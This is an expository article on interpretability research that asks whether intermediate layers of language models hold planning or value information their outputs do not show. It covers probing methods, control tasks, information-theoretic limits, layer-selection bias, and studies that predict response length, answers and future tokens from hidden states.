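# Whether intermediate layers of language models encode planning and value information absent from their final outputs

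## What it means for a layer to know more than the output shows

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. It computes each prediction in a series of stages called layers. Anyone with a copy of the model can record the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, or change them while the model runs. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, have used this access to ask whether the middle layers hold information that the output does not show. Some look for plans, meaning what the model will write or do several steps later. Others look for values, meaning how well an action or an answer is likely to turn out.

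People who think intermediate layers encode information absent from the output often say that models "know more than they show". Here "know" can only mean that the activations at some layer carry information, while "show" has at least three possible meanings, which require different evidence.

### From text to probabilities

A model works on tokens, strings of characters that may be a whole word, a punctuation mark or a fragment with no meaning of its own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers it learned in training. At this point "bat" has the same vector in a story about baseball as in one about caves.

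Each layer then updates the vectors in two steps. First, attention carries information between positions by computing a weight for each position it can access and adding a weighted mix of the information from those positions. This can remove the animal features from the vector for "bat" when "baseball" appears earlier in the text. Then a small feed-forward network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. In most text-generating models, attention can access only the current and earlier positions, so the vector at position $t$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$.

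The vector at one layer and one position is a hidden state. Neither attention nor the MLP overwrites the hidden state that it receives; each adds its result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update like this, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

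Here $h_\ell$ stands for the hidden states after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the sum after attention has added its output. Expanding the formula back to the first layer shows that the hidden state at any layer is the original token vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

After the last layer, $L$, an output map turns the hidden state at position $t$ into a prediction. It rescales the state and multiplies it by a matrix $U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives one score per token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities:

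$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_{L,t})\big)$$

LN denotes the rescaling. A program picks a token from $p_t$, either the most probable one or a random draw, and appends it to the text, and then the computation runs again. "Final output" means these probabilities and the token chosen from them. It does not include the last layer's hidden state, $h_{L,t}$, and much of what follows depends on this distinction.

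In the update formula, attention in layer $\ell$ uses the states that other positions had after layer $\ell-1$. No attention comes after the last layer, so only the output map at position $t$ uses $h_{L,t}$. A middle layer at position $t$ can hold information about a word ten tokens away, which attention can pass to later positions, but that information has no obvious use in the last layer at $t$. If plans exist, the middle layers are therefore a natural place to look for them.

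### Plans and values

Planning information is information in a hidden state about tokens, actions or goals beyond the next step. This definition is deliberately weak. It includes a state at the start of a line of verse that predicts the line's last word, but also a state after "once" that predicts the "time" in "once upon a time" three tokens later, which is hardly a plan. The definition leaves open how far ahead the information reaches and whether the model uses it.

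Value information is information about expected results. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with acting for reward, and it has nothing to do with moral values. Take a situation $s$, an action $a$, a final reward $R$ and a policy $\pi$, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The state value and the action value are

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,\ \pi \text{ from here on}]$$

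$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,\ a \text{ now},\ \pi \text{ thereafter}]$$

$V$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. For a language model, $s$ is the text so far, and $a$ may be a token, a command to a website or a complete answer.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, scored the actions of language model agents differently in two environments. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they estimated $Q$ for each candidate click by letting the model play on 40 times and averaging the final reward. In a 5×5 grid with obstacles, they scored each move by minus the number of steps that would remain to the goal on the part of the map revealed so far. The grid score assumes that the agent then takes the shortest path, but one of their models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached the goal in only 12.64% of episodes. For this model, the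 score must often differ greatly from the result it could expect. A probe that recovers the grid score has therefore found something like a distance map, not the model's forecast of its own success.

### Three ways to be absent

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly, but a researcher finds that the hidden state at layer 20 indicates the right answer. In what sense was the right answer missing from the output?

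The information may be absent from the token or action that the model picked. This is the easiest claim to establish and the weakest, because a single choice leaves out nearly all the information in the model's output probabilities. A model that gives 51% to one answer and 49% to another can pick the same token as a model that gives them 99% and 1%.

A layer may hold information that cannot be recovered from the output probabilities $p_t$. *Inside-Out* (2025) studies this case. It defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some function of its internal states ranks candidate answers better than every external function, meaning any function that uses only what an observer can see, such as token probabilities. In three language models, a classifier on internal states outperformed scoring methods based on token probabilities by an average relative gap of 40%. However, the definition covers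 every possible external function, and an experiment can test only some of them.

The information may also be absent from the last layer, meaning that a probe cannot decode it from $h_{L,t}$ either. Only this claim contrasts the middle layers with the last one. To support it, a researcher has to train the same kind of probe on the last layer, with the same data and care, and show that it fails. The wrong answer in the example is no evidence for this claim, because a probe may decode the right answer as easily from layer 32 as from layer 20 even when the output map favours something else.

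*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) looks for hidden knowledge in models that generate human movement from a sentence. Such a model refines noise into motion over many steps, and at every step it produces an estimate of the finished motion. A fifth of the way through, a simple probe on one layer explained 85% of the variance in the final motion's balance, while the balance calculated directly from the estimate explained 78%. But when Ghorbani gave the estimate a readout as flexible and well tuned as any on the layer, it explained 89%, and adding the layer gained nothing. For one quantity, the rate at which jumping bodies fall, the layers still added about 0.08 to the share of variance explained early in the process. Real gaps can therefore exist, but the usual comparison greatly overstates them because it gives a trained readout only to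 the layer. Whether language models behave the same way has to be tested, and that test also requires giving the output a readout as flexible as the layer's.

### Equal policies, unequal values

Some value information has no reason to reach the output in the first place. Take an agent on a grid that can go left or right. In situation A, three steps remain after a left move and five after a right move, so the action values are (−3, −5). In situation B the goal is much further off and the values are (−13, −15). Let the agent turn values into probabilities by a softmax, also known as a Boltzmann policy:

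$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, use a rule of this form to infer an agent's values from its moves. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of going left in situation A is

$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+e^{-5}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.881$$

In situation B, every term has an extra factor of $e^{-10}$, which cancels, so the probability is again 0.881. The state values are about −3.2 in situation A and −13.2 in situation B. An observer who sees only the action probabilities cannot tell the two situations apart, because the policy depends only on the differences between action values.

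A probe that recovers the level from a middle layer has therefore found information that could not be read from the action probabilities. An agent needs the ranking of the actions to choose well, and this policy's probabilities do show the ranking, since left is more probable than right. Luo and colleagues report many decisions in which a probe ranks the actions correctly but the agent still takes the worse one. Unlike a missing level, that discrepancy needs an explanation.

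The example is simplified, because a real model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens, not two moves. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) includes a proof sketch that, for almost all settings of a model's parameters, two different prompts give different distributions over the full vocabulary. Situations A and B would then differ somewhere in the output, perhaps only in the last decimal places of an irrelevant token's probability. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers do not have, but other researchers have trained networks that often recover a prompt from the output distribution, so the point is not only theoretical. When information is described as absent from the probabilities, someone has nearly always checked only a few of them.

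### Why earlier layers always hold at least as much

Information theory offers a general result here, and it cuts against the excitement. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ that comes from learning $X$. By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on $X$ can increase it. For any function $f$,

$$I(Y; f(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

Now let $Y$ be any target at all: the last word of the paragraph, the reward at the end of the episode. The model computes the last state at position $t$ from the layer-$\ell$ states at positions 1 to $t$, it computes those from the tokens $x_1$ to $x_t$, and it computes the output from the last state. So

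$$I(Y; p_t) \le I(Y; h_{L,t}) \le I(Y; h_{\ell,1},\dots,h_{\ell,t}) \le I(Y; x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The layer-$\ell$ states together hold at least as much information about the target as the last state does. This is true of every such model, even an untrained one with random weights. The input text, in turn, holds at least as much information about the target as any layer. For example, a prompt that lists the walls of a maze already determines the length of every shortest path through it, but nobody would say that the prompt knows those lengths.

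*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) showed that simple classifiers do better on the deeper layers of an image classifier, even though the network adds no new information as it processes an image. The layers rearrange the information into a form that a later step can easily use. So the questions to ask about a middle layer are whether its information is in a usable form, a notion that researchers have since made precise, and whether the model then uses it.

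For language models, the inequalities may be equalities. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts lead to different last-token states, and that ordinary training does not change this. They also compared the states for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer. If the last state identifies the whole prompt, it contains all the information in the prompt, so nothing is strictly missing from the last layer. They conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason.

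I take that as a result about exact arithmetic more than about practice.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) likewise found no exact collisions, but long contexts and coarse rounding of the model's numbers can substantially shrink the separation between states. Even when a difference exists, it may be useless. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) argues that a model counts as invertible only if someone can feasibly find and run the inverse. A claim that the last layer lacks some information should therefore state which probes failed to find it there and how much data they had.

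The inequality applies to all the layer-$\ell$ states up to $t$ taken together and guarantees nothing about any one of them. Before the first layer, the vector at the last position reflects little beyond the current token, and attention adds information from other positions layer by layer. A single middle-layer state can therefore hold less about a target than the final-layer state at the same position. Many probes read only one state, including the grid probe of Luo and colleagues, which uses the state at the end of the prompt. When such a probe does better at a middle layer than at the final layer, that result does not follow from the inequality.

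### Four ways to look inside

A probe is a small model, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a language model's hidden states and then tests on new cases. A good score shows that the property can be decoded from those states. But as Okcu and colleagues stress, it does not show that the language model uses the property, and part of the score may come from what the probe itself learned to compute.

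In activation patching, a researcher copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. If the output shifts towards that of the first run, the copied state contained something that affects the output, though it may also have contained much besides the plan or value being studied.

Steering means adding a chosen vector, such as a direction found by a probe, to the model's hidden states during a run. If behaviour changes as predicted, the direction can influence the output. But the model may ordinarily rely on other directions, and Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that works is not necessarily the only one.

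In layer ablation, a researcher removes or disables a layer and measures what the model can no longer do. If the model loses an ability, the intact model depended on that layer for it. The result doesn't show whether the layer held a plan, held value information, or only passed along something that later layers needed.

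## How much of a probe's success belongs to the probe

Most claims that a middle layer holds a plan or a value start from a probe's score. But a flexible enough probe can itself learn to compute the property from the hidden state, and its score then reflects the probe's capacity as much as what the language model has computed.

The simplest probe is linear. For a property with $K$ possible labels, it computes one score per label from the hidden state $h$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

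$$q(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)_y$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ to make the correct labels more probable. A linear probe can only weight and add the numbers in $h$, so its success suggests that the state encodes the property along fixed directions. An MLP probe puts nonlinear units between $h$ and the scores, so it can combine features in ways a linear probe cannot.

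Even a linear probe has a lot of capacity. Each hidden state in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can generally fit any two-way labelling of 4,097 examples perfectly, even one made by coin flips. Larger models tend to have longer hidden states, which give the probe more capacity. Testing on new examples guards against mistaking memorised labels for information in the model, unless the new examples repeat something the probe could memorise, such as a word.

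### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this memorising. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task they drew a tag at random for every word in the vocabulary and attached it to that word wherever it occurred, so that "dog" might count as a preposition throughout. No language model can have learned these arbitrary tags from text. The probe has to memorise them word by word. The measure they derived is

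$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" compares a probe's accuracy on real part-of-speech tags with its accuracy on tags assigned to words at random, and calls the difference selectivity. On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model with recurrent layers instead of attention, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more flexible probe therefore gained 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 left the real score almost unchanged and reduced the random-tag score to 80.6%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training and was then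 the usual way to restrain it, did not have this effect.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. On ELMo's second layer, real accuracy was 0.6 points lower than on the first, but selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. A researcher who ranks a middle layer against the last by accuracy alone risks preferring one only because it makes words easier to identify.

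Control tasks can also be used with numerical targets, which probes for plans and values often need. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) subtract the share of variance explained on the control task from the share explained on the real task. They draw the control labels from the distribution of the real ones, and where the real target depends on two or three successive tokens, they give each pair or triple a random value. A comparable control for a probe that predicts the number of steps left in a maze would assign each combination of map and position a random number of steps and keep it the same in every run. If the probe did equally well on those numbers, it could have got its real score just by recognising places on maps.

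### The colour of objects

A case in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how badly a probe can mislead without a control. Nadaf gave six language models twelve simple tasks and trained probes to recover the answers from the models' hidden states. In one task, the model receives the name of an object and should give its colour. The task used 85 objects, each in eight phrasings. The probe was an MLP with 1,024 hidden units that assigned a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and it counted as right if the true colour was among its ten most probable tokens. Nadaf trained it on 80% of the objects and tested it on the rest.

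On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.824 at layer 4 of 32, but an identical control probe, trained after Nadaf had randomly reassigned the colours among the objects, scored 0.882. The probe's 0.824 is far above what ten random guesses from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens would score, but it isn't good evidence that the model retrieves colours very early. The task has only about eight different colours, so a probe that ignores the object and lists the common ones will nearly always include the right answer in its ten guesses. Across all six models, real scores ran from 0.82 to 0.88, and every control score was higher.

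The apparent finding is therefore void. The control's lead is not meaningful either. A fifth of 85 objects is 17, so the difference between 0.824 and 0.882 is about one object.

Nadaf's control also revealed a different fault from the one Hewitt and Liang had in mind. Their test sentences mostly repeat words from the training sentences, so a probe can score well on the control by memorising. Nadaf's test objects were new to the probe, so it could not have memorised their random colours, and the control probe's 0.882 must come from how often each colour occurs. A much simpler baseline that always guesses the most frequent answers would also have revealed the problem.

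The layers may still encode the colours. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output map to an intermediate layer, put the right colour among the ten most probable tokens in 72.9% of cases in the base version of Google's Gemma-2-9B. That figure is hard to interpret too, because every prompt contains a keyword for the task, and a layer that merely favoured colour words would do well. Some probe results do pass the control. When the task was to name the broader category a word belongs to, the probe on the instruction-tuned Gemma scored 0.941 with real labels and 0.169 with random ones.

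### What a control score measures

Hewitt and Liang assume that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2 by training the same probes on a copy whose weights they had reset to random values. Control accuracy would have stayed the same if it depended on the probe alone, but it fell from 69.58% to 45.71% for an MLP probe and from 48.75% to 35.76% for a linear one. GPT-2's training had evidently made words easier to tell apart, which is what the control task requires. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe memorises readily or that the layer represents each word's identity clearly, and a researcher cannot tell which from selectivity alone.

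Li and colleagues also tested their own method, which attaches no probe but trains a series of vectors to place before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label. On the trained network this method had the lowest selectivity of the three, 19.80 points, against 24.43 for the MLP probe and 40.81 for the linear one. On the random network it got 13.14% of the real tags right, hardly better than the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP probe reached 47.89%. The new method is therefore the worst of the three by selectivity but clearly the best by the untrained-network test. Both tests are worth running, because control labels indicate how well the probe could score on a given layer by memorising, while an untrained network indicates how much of the score depends on the weights that the model learned.

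### Usable information

These difficulties all come from treating a probe's score as a property of the layer, when it belongs to the layer and the probe together. The idea of usable information makes this explicit. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed readouts, for example all linear probes. The usable information in $h$ about a target $Y$ is the number of bits by which access to $h$ improves the best prediction that the family can make:

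$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y) = \min_{q \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 q(Y)\big] - \min_{q \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 q(Y \mid h)\big]$$

In the first term, the readout gets no hidden state, so it can only use the overall frequencies of the labels. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information, which no layer can increase, but if $\mathcal V$ is a limited family, a layer can increase the formula's value.

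Suppose layer 5 stores two independent random bits, and the target is whether they differ. No linear probe can do better than guessing, because each bit is uninformative without the other and a weighted sum cannot compare them. Layer 5 therefore has no usable information for linear probes. Layer 6 compares the bits and stores the result, which gives a linear probe one bit of usable information. The mutual information with the target is one bit at both layers. An MLP probe could predict the target from layer 5 by comparing the bits itself, so its success would not show that the model had worked out the answer by that layer.

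A second approach counts how much data the probe needs. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. The sender divides the data into blocks and sends the first at full cost, $\log_2 K$ bits per label. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next, since a label to which the probe gives high probability takes few bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on to the last block. For blocks $B_1, \dots, B_m$, the total is

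$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{m} \sum_{j \in B_i} -\log_2 q_{i-1}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

where $q_{i-1}$ is the probe trained on the blocks before $B_i$. This is description-length probing. If the layer has the property in an accessible form, the probe picks it up from a few examples and the later blocks are cheap. Random tags stay expensive for longer, because with 45 of them each new word costs about 5.5 bits the first time it appears. Two probes can end with the same accuracy and have very different totals.

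Hewitt and Liang had already found some evidence of this effect. Their part-of-speech probes became more selective when trained on fewer sentences, so the real tags evidently took fewer examples to learn than the random ones. On a harder task, identifying which word in the sentence each word depends on, probes trained on fewer sentences lost much of their accuracy on the real labels. A probe may need many examples to learn a property that the model does encode.

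### Reading every layer through the last layer's map

The logit lens avoids the trouble with flexible probes because it doesn't train a probe. In terms of usable information, its family $\mathcal V$ contains only the model's own output map. But that map was trained on the last layer. An earlier layer may hold the same information along other directions, in which case the logit lens will fail to decode it and the layer will wrongly appear to lack it.

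An experiment on TabPFN-3 in *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect. TabPFN-3 receives rows of a table with their labels and predicts the labels of further rows. It is not a language model, but it has 24 similar layers, numbered 0 to 23, and one output stage that a researcher can apply to any of them. Gong and colleagues did so on 72 classification datasets, then trained a separate linear readout for each layer they analysed and compared the average accuracies.

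| Readout | Layer 2 | Layer 23 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own output stage | 80.4% | 87.4% | 7.0 points |
| A linear readout trained for that layer | 82.2% | 85.6% | 3.4 points |

Layer 2 does 1.8 points better with its own readout than with the model's output stage, so some of its apparent weakness came from a mismatch with that stage. Trained readouts remove about half the benefit of depth, but part of that reduction arises because the trained readout does 1.8 points worse than the model's own stage on the last layer, perhaps because it had only half of the unlabelled rows in each dataset to learn from. The remaining gain from depth is 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.8), which a mismatch with the output stage cannot explain. The quality of the probabilities improved greatly with depth under the model's own stage but showed no clear change under the matched readouts.

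The experiment cannot show how large these effects are in language models, but the biases run in the same directions there. Applying the output map to every layer puts early layers at a disadvantage, while comparing a trained probe with the model's unmodified output favours the probe, as it did in Ghorbani's motion models.

### Better features in the middle

Middle layers often do better than the last layer even when every layer is tested the same way, and the reasons need not involve planning. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the hidden states of each layer in several language models as summaries of a text and tested them on 32 tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network.

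The tasks included sorting customers' questions to a bank by intent, grouping scientific papers by subject and finding duplicate questions on a forum. They all test for properties of text the model has already read, rather than what it will write ten tokens later or how well an answer will turn out, so the results are not evidence of plans or values. The results also don't show that the last layer has lost the information. It may just be easier for a classifier to use in a middle layer, because the last layer represents it in a form suited to choosing the next token.

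A comparison with image models supports that reading. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising towards the final layers in four image models that do not generate images piece by piece. In a fifth, which learns by predicting the next patch of an image, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as it does in language models. Next-step prediction seems to make the last layers specialise.

For research on planning, the result is most useful as a baseline. Suppose a probe for a future action peaks at mid-depth, where it scores five points higher than at the last layer. If a probe for the prompt's topic has the same peak and margin, the peak is a general feature of the network and is little evidence about plans.

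### The best of many layers

Studies of this kind usually test a probe on every layer and report the best score. That score is biased upwards, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favors those that were raised by chance.

Take a model with 32 layers, and suppose that a probe's true accuracy is 70% at all of them. With 200 test examples, the standard error of each measured accuracy is

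$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

The largest of 32 independent normal draws is on average about 2.1 standard errors above the mean. The "best layer" will therefore score about 77% and seem to beat the last layer by nearly 7 points, even though all the layers are equally good. Real layers are not independent, because neighbouring layers share most of their contents and all layers are tested on the same examples, so the bias is smaller in practice, but it doesn't vanish. It gets worse if a study credits a model with an answer that appears at any layer, as one could with a model's guesses at chess moves.

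To keep the choice of layer from biasing the result, the researcher can split the data into three parts. The researcher trains probes for all layers on the first part, picks a layer using the second, and measures only that layer and the last one on the third. Because the third part was not used to pick the layer, any advantage the chosen layer shows there over the last one does not come from the choice.

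Nadaf divided the inputs only into training and test sets and judged each task by the best of 16 layers, or 21 in the Gemma models. The control score comes from the layer that did best on the real labels, so the selection inflates the real score but not the control score. This makes the negative result on colours more convincing, because the probe scored below the control despite this advantage, but it makes small positive results look weaker. For capital cities in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the probe scored 0.118 against a control of 0.007, a lead of about two of the 18 countries in the test set.

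The claim that some intermediate layer does best in nearly every task has the same weakness. If a network had 24 equally good layers, chance alone would make a layer other than the last the best in 23 tasks out of 24. Skean and colleagues' averages over all 32 tasks are better evidence for their conclusion, because they favour the middle of the network in three different kinds of model, and chance would not favour the same region each time.

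### Decodable but unused, used but hard to decode

If a probe passes every test so far, the layer holds the information in an accessible form, but the model may still not use it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what can be decoded with what the model uses in a 12-layer image model trained to count black shapes on a grid. The model splits each image into patches and keeps a hidden state for each patch, plus one at an extra position from which it reads its answer. At each layer, they trained linear probes to recover the number of objects. They also copied hidden states from one image's run into another's.

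In the middle layers, the probes recovered the count poorly from the patches that contained objects, yet the states at those patches affected the answer. Huang and Chang took an image with two objects and a copy with one removed, then transplanted the state of the shared object from the two-object image into the one-object image. The model's answer for the one-object image changed from 1 to 2, even though the transplant added no object. A weak probe score would have led a researcher to dismiss states that the model was using.

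The relation was reversed in the final layers, where probes on the object patches were right more than 90% of the time but patching those states no longer changed the answer. Similarly, a probe could read the count from the extra position with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that position changed the answer only in layers near the end.

Part of this was predictable. No attention follows the last layer, so the final states of the object patches cannot reach the answer. For the same reason, a plan that a probe finds in a language model's last-layer states at earlier positions can't affect the next token.

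The result for the middle layers is less clear. Patching replaces a whole state, which may carry more than the count, and a nonlinear probe might have read those layers better. Transplanting one object's state from an image of three objects into a version showing only that object raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The middle-layer state apparently carries a partial contribution to the count, which later layers combine with others. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images in one small model, so the study shows that such mismatches occur but not how common they are in language models.

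### Controls for a claim about plans or values

A probe on layer 20 of a language model that plays a text adventure might predict which of four doors the model will choose ten moves later, and be right 80% of the time on new games. Researchers would need to run several other tests on the same probe before concluding that layer 20 holds a plan that the output doesn't show.

1. The last layer, at the same position, with the same training data and the same effort at tuning. If the probe scores 80% there as well, the middle of the network has no advantage over its end.

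2. The raw input, for instance counts of the words in the prompt or the average of their vectors before the first layer. A prompt that mentions a red key may give away the red door. Since the full text always determines the hidden states, the fair comparison uses the same limited family of readouts on both. The quantity of interest is $I_{\mathcal V}(h_{20} \to Y) - I_{\mathcal V}(x \to Y)$, where $x$ is the input in the chosen form: how much more the layers have made available to that kind of probe.

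3. An untrained copy of the network. Random layers still mix neighbouring words together, and a probe can exploit the mixture. When Li and colleagues had probes sort names and other phrases into types such as person or date, an MLP on the random GPT-2 got 35.87% right, against 15.91% for always guessing the most common type.

4. Control labels with the same frequencies as the real ones. The researcher has to attach them to whatever the probe could memorise, which here may be the map of the game more than any single word. Guessing the most common door belongs here too, because if players choose it 75% of the time, a score of 80% is unimpressive.

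5. Held-out tasks. Nadaf's split, which kept test objects out of training in all eight phrasings, checks whether a probe works on new inputs to a familiar task. A stricter test trains the probe on one kind of game and applies it unchanged to another, or trains it to predict success on trivia questions and tries it on arithmetic. A probe that transfers has probably found something the tasks share. Failure is harder to interpret: the probe may have relied on cues peculiar to the first task, or the model may represent the same property differently in each.

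## Probes for upcoming text and planned actions

Probes can predict a good deal about text that a model has not yet written, from single tokens to the length of a whole response. It is less clear that these predictions reflect plans. The prompt affects both the hidden states and the response, so a probe may predict the response from information that the model will not use to write it.

Future Lens (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an early probe for upcoming text, used linear approximations to predict tokens beyond the next one from a single hidden state. Any such method will succeed some of the time, because set phrases such as "once upon a time" have predictable continuations.

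Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, studied Blocksworld, a task that seems to need foresight. A solver rearranges piles of coloured blocks into a goal arrangement, one block at a time. Men and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, to fill in the missing colour in each step of a written solution, then probed the models on 400 correctly solved six-step problems. At the first step, a probe on the Llama model predicted the colour needed at the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51, compared with about 0.17 for a random guess among six colours.

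The prompt partly reveals the answer, because its goal arrangement lists which block should rest on which. The sixth step puts down the last block, so the answer is likely to be one of the few colours that support another block in that arrangement. A probe on the words of the prompt would show how much this clue helps. The 0.51 is also a maximum, from a test set of only 80 problems.

Men and colleagues also hid the colours in all earlier steps from the model's attention and then restored one step at a time. In Vicuna, restoring only the second step raised the probability of the right answer at the sixth step by 0.24. They conclude that the model prepares more than its next move. But a model with no foresight would also need the earlier moves, because they show where the blocks are now.

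### Plans and predictable continuations

Suppose a prompt asks for a letter of complaint, and a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicts that the letter will close with "Yours faithfully". The model may store that closing in its hidden states and use it 200 tokens later, or it may determine the closing only when it gets there, by attending back to the request. The early state holds a plan if it helps cause the later words, but the closing is only a predictable continuation if the prompt causes both the state and the words independently.

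A probe's score alone can't separate these cases. The hidden state $h$ at the end of a prompt $x$ is a function of $x$, so for any later text $Y$

$$I(Y; h \mid x) = 0$$

The model's hidden state can only make information from the prompt easier to use. Researchers can test whether it does by comparing a probe on the state with an equally flexible probe on the prompt. To show that the model uses that information, they have to change the state and see whether the later text changes, as some have done with planned rhymes.

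The same formula limits what the state at the end of a prompt can encode. If a program samples two stories from the same prompt, one about an owl and one about a parrot, the state at the end of the prompt is identical for both. It may encode that either bird is likely, but it can't encode which one will appear. Many studies avoid this problem by always taking the most probable token, so each prompt has exactly one response.

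### Length, steps and answers

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded the hidden states at the end of a prompt and trained probes to predict six properties of the whole response. Two were structural properties, namely the response's length in tokens and the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem. Two concerned content that appears later in the response, such as the animal the model adds to a story and the option it picks in a multiple-choice question after a short explanation. The last two were whether the model would answer a hard question correctly and whether it would judge a factual statement correctly.

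Dong and colleagues used eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of them base models and four tuned to follow instructions. Each probe was an MLP with one hidden layer of between 1 and 1,024 units. The predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the real ones, more strongly in the tuned models, and the probes beat random guessing on the other four properties. Small probes were enough, as performance levelled off at around 8 hidden units for correctness, 16 for structure and 32 for content. Probes trained on one dataset also worked, though less well, on another, such as a different set of maths problems.

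All six targets can be guessed to some extent from the prompt. Some questions invite long answers, a long calculation needs many steps, and an obscure medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. A probe could use these cues alone to beat random guessing, the baseline for the classification tasks. Testing on a second dataset rules out reliance on quirks of the first, but not on cues that the two share.

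Dong and colleagues argue that because the information emerges over several layers and is not present in the initial vectors, it must come from learned computation. But it could still come from the prompt's topic. Their prompts for a given task and model end in the same characters, so the initial vector at the last position is the same for every prompt. Anything a probe finds at that position, including the topic, must have arrived through the layers.

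The danger of such cues is clearest in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, in which Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models during their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They used 12 tasks and two models: Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on those tasks. They expected the smaller model to reason more directly and so to show the most planning that the tasks were likely to elicit.

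In this smaller model, a probe on the first tokens of the reasoning predicted its total length well on two tasks. One, Parity, asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The model works through the list item by item, so a longer list means longer reasoning, and the probe can predict the total from the length of the input alone. Another task, Cycle, gives a list of connections between points and asks whether a path joins two of them. The length of the reasoning in Cycle depends on the path, not the size of the input, and the probe could not predict it reliably. Dong and colleagues' results for length and step counts would need a similar check for whether input length alone explains them.

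Xu and colleagues found the same contrast when they probed for the final answer. In Parity, they measured the probability that the probe assigned to the right answer after the model had counted each of the last digits. For the smaller model, it was 0.51 with one digit left to count and 0.97 after the model had counted it. For Qwen3-32B, it was 0.51 and 0.94. The uncounted digit was already in the prompt, so either model could have determined the answer by looking one step ahead, but the probe detected no sign that either had done so.

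On questions of general knowledge and common sense, by contrast, the probe often picked up the answer within the first few tokens. This fits the multiple-choice result of Dong and colleagues, whose questions also tested common sense. A model that can answer such a question without reasoning may have worked out the answer by the end of the prompt, before it writes its explanation. On almost all of Xu and colleagues' tasks, however, the best early probe was less accurate than the same model answering without a chain of thought, so probing the hidden states revealed less about the final answer than asking the model directly.

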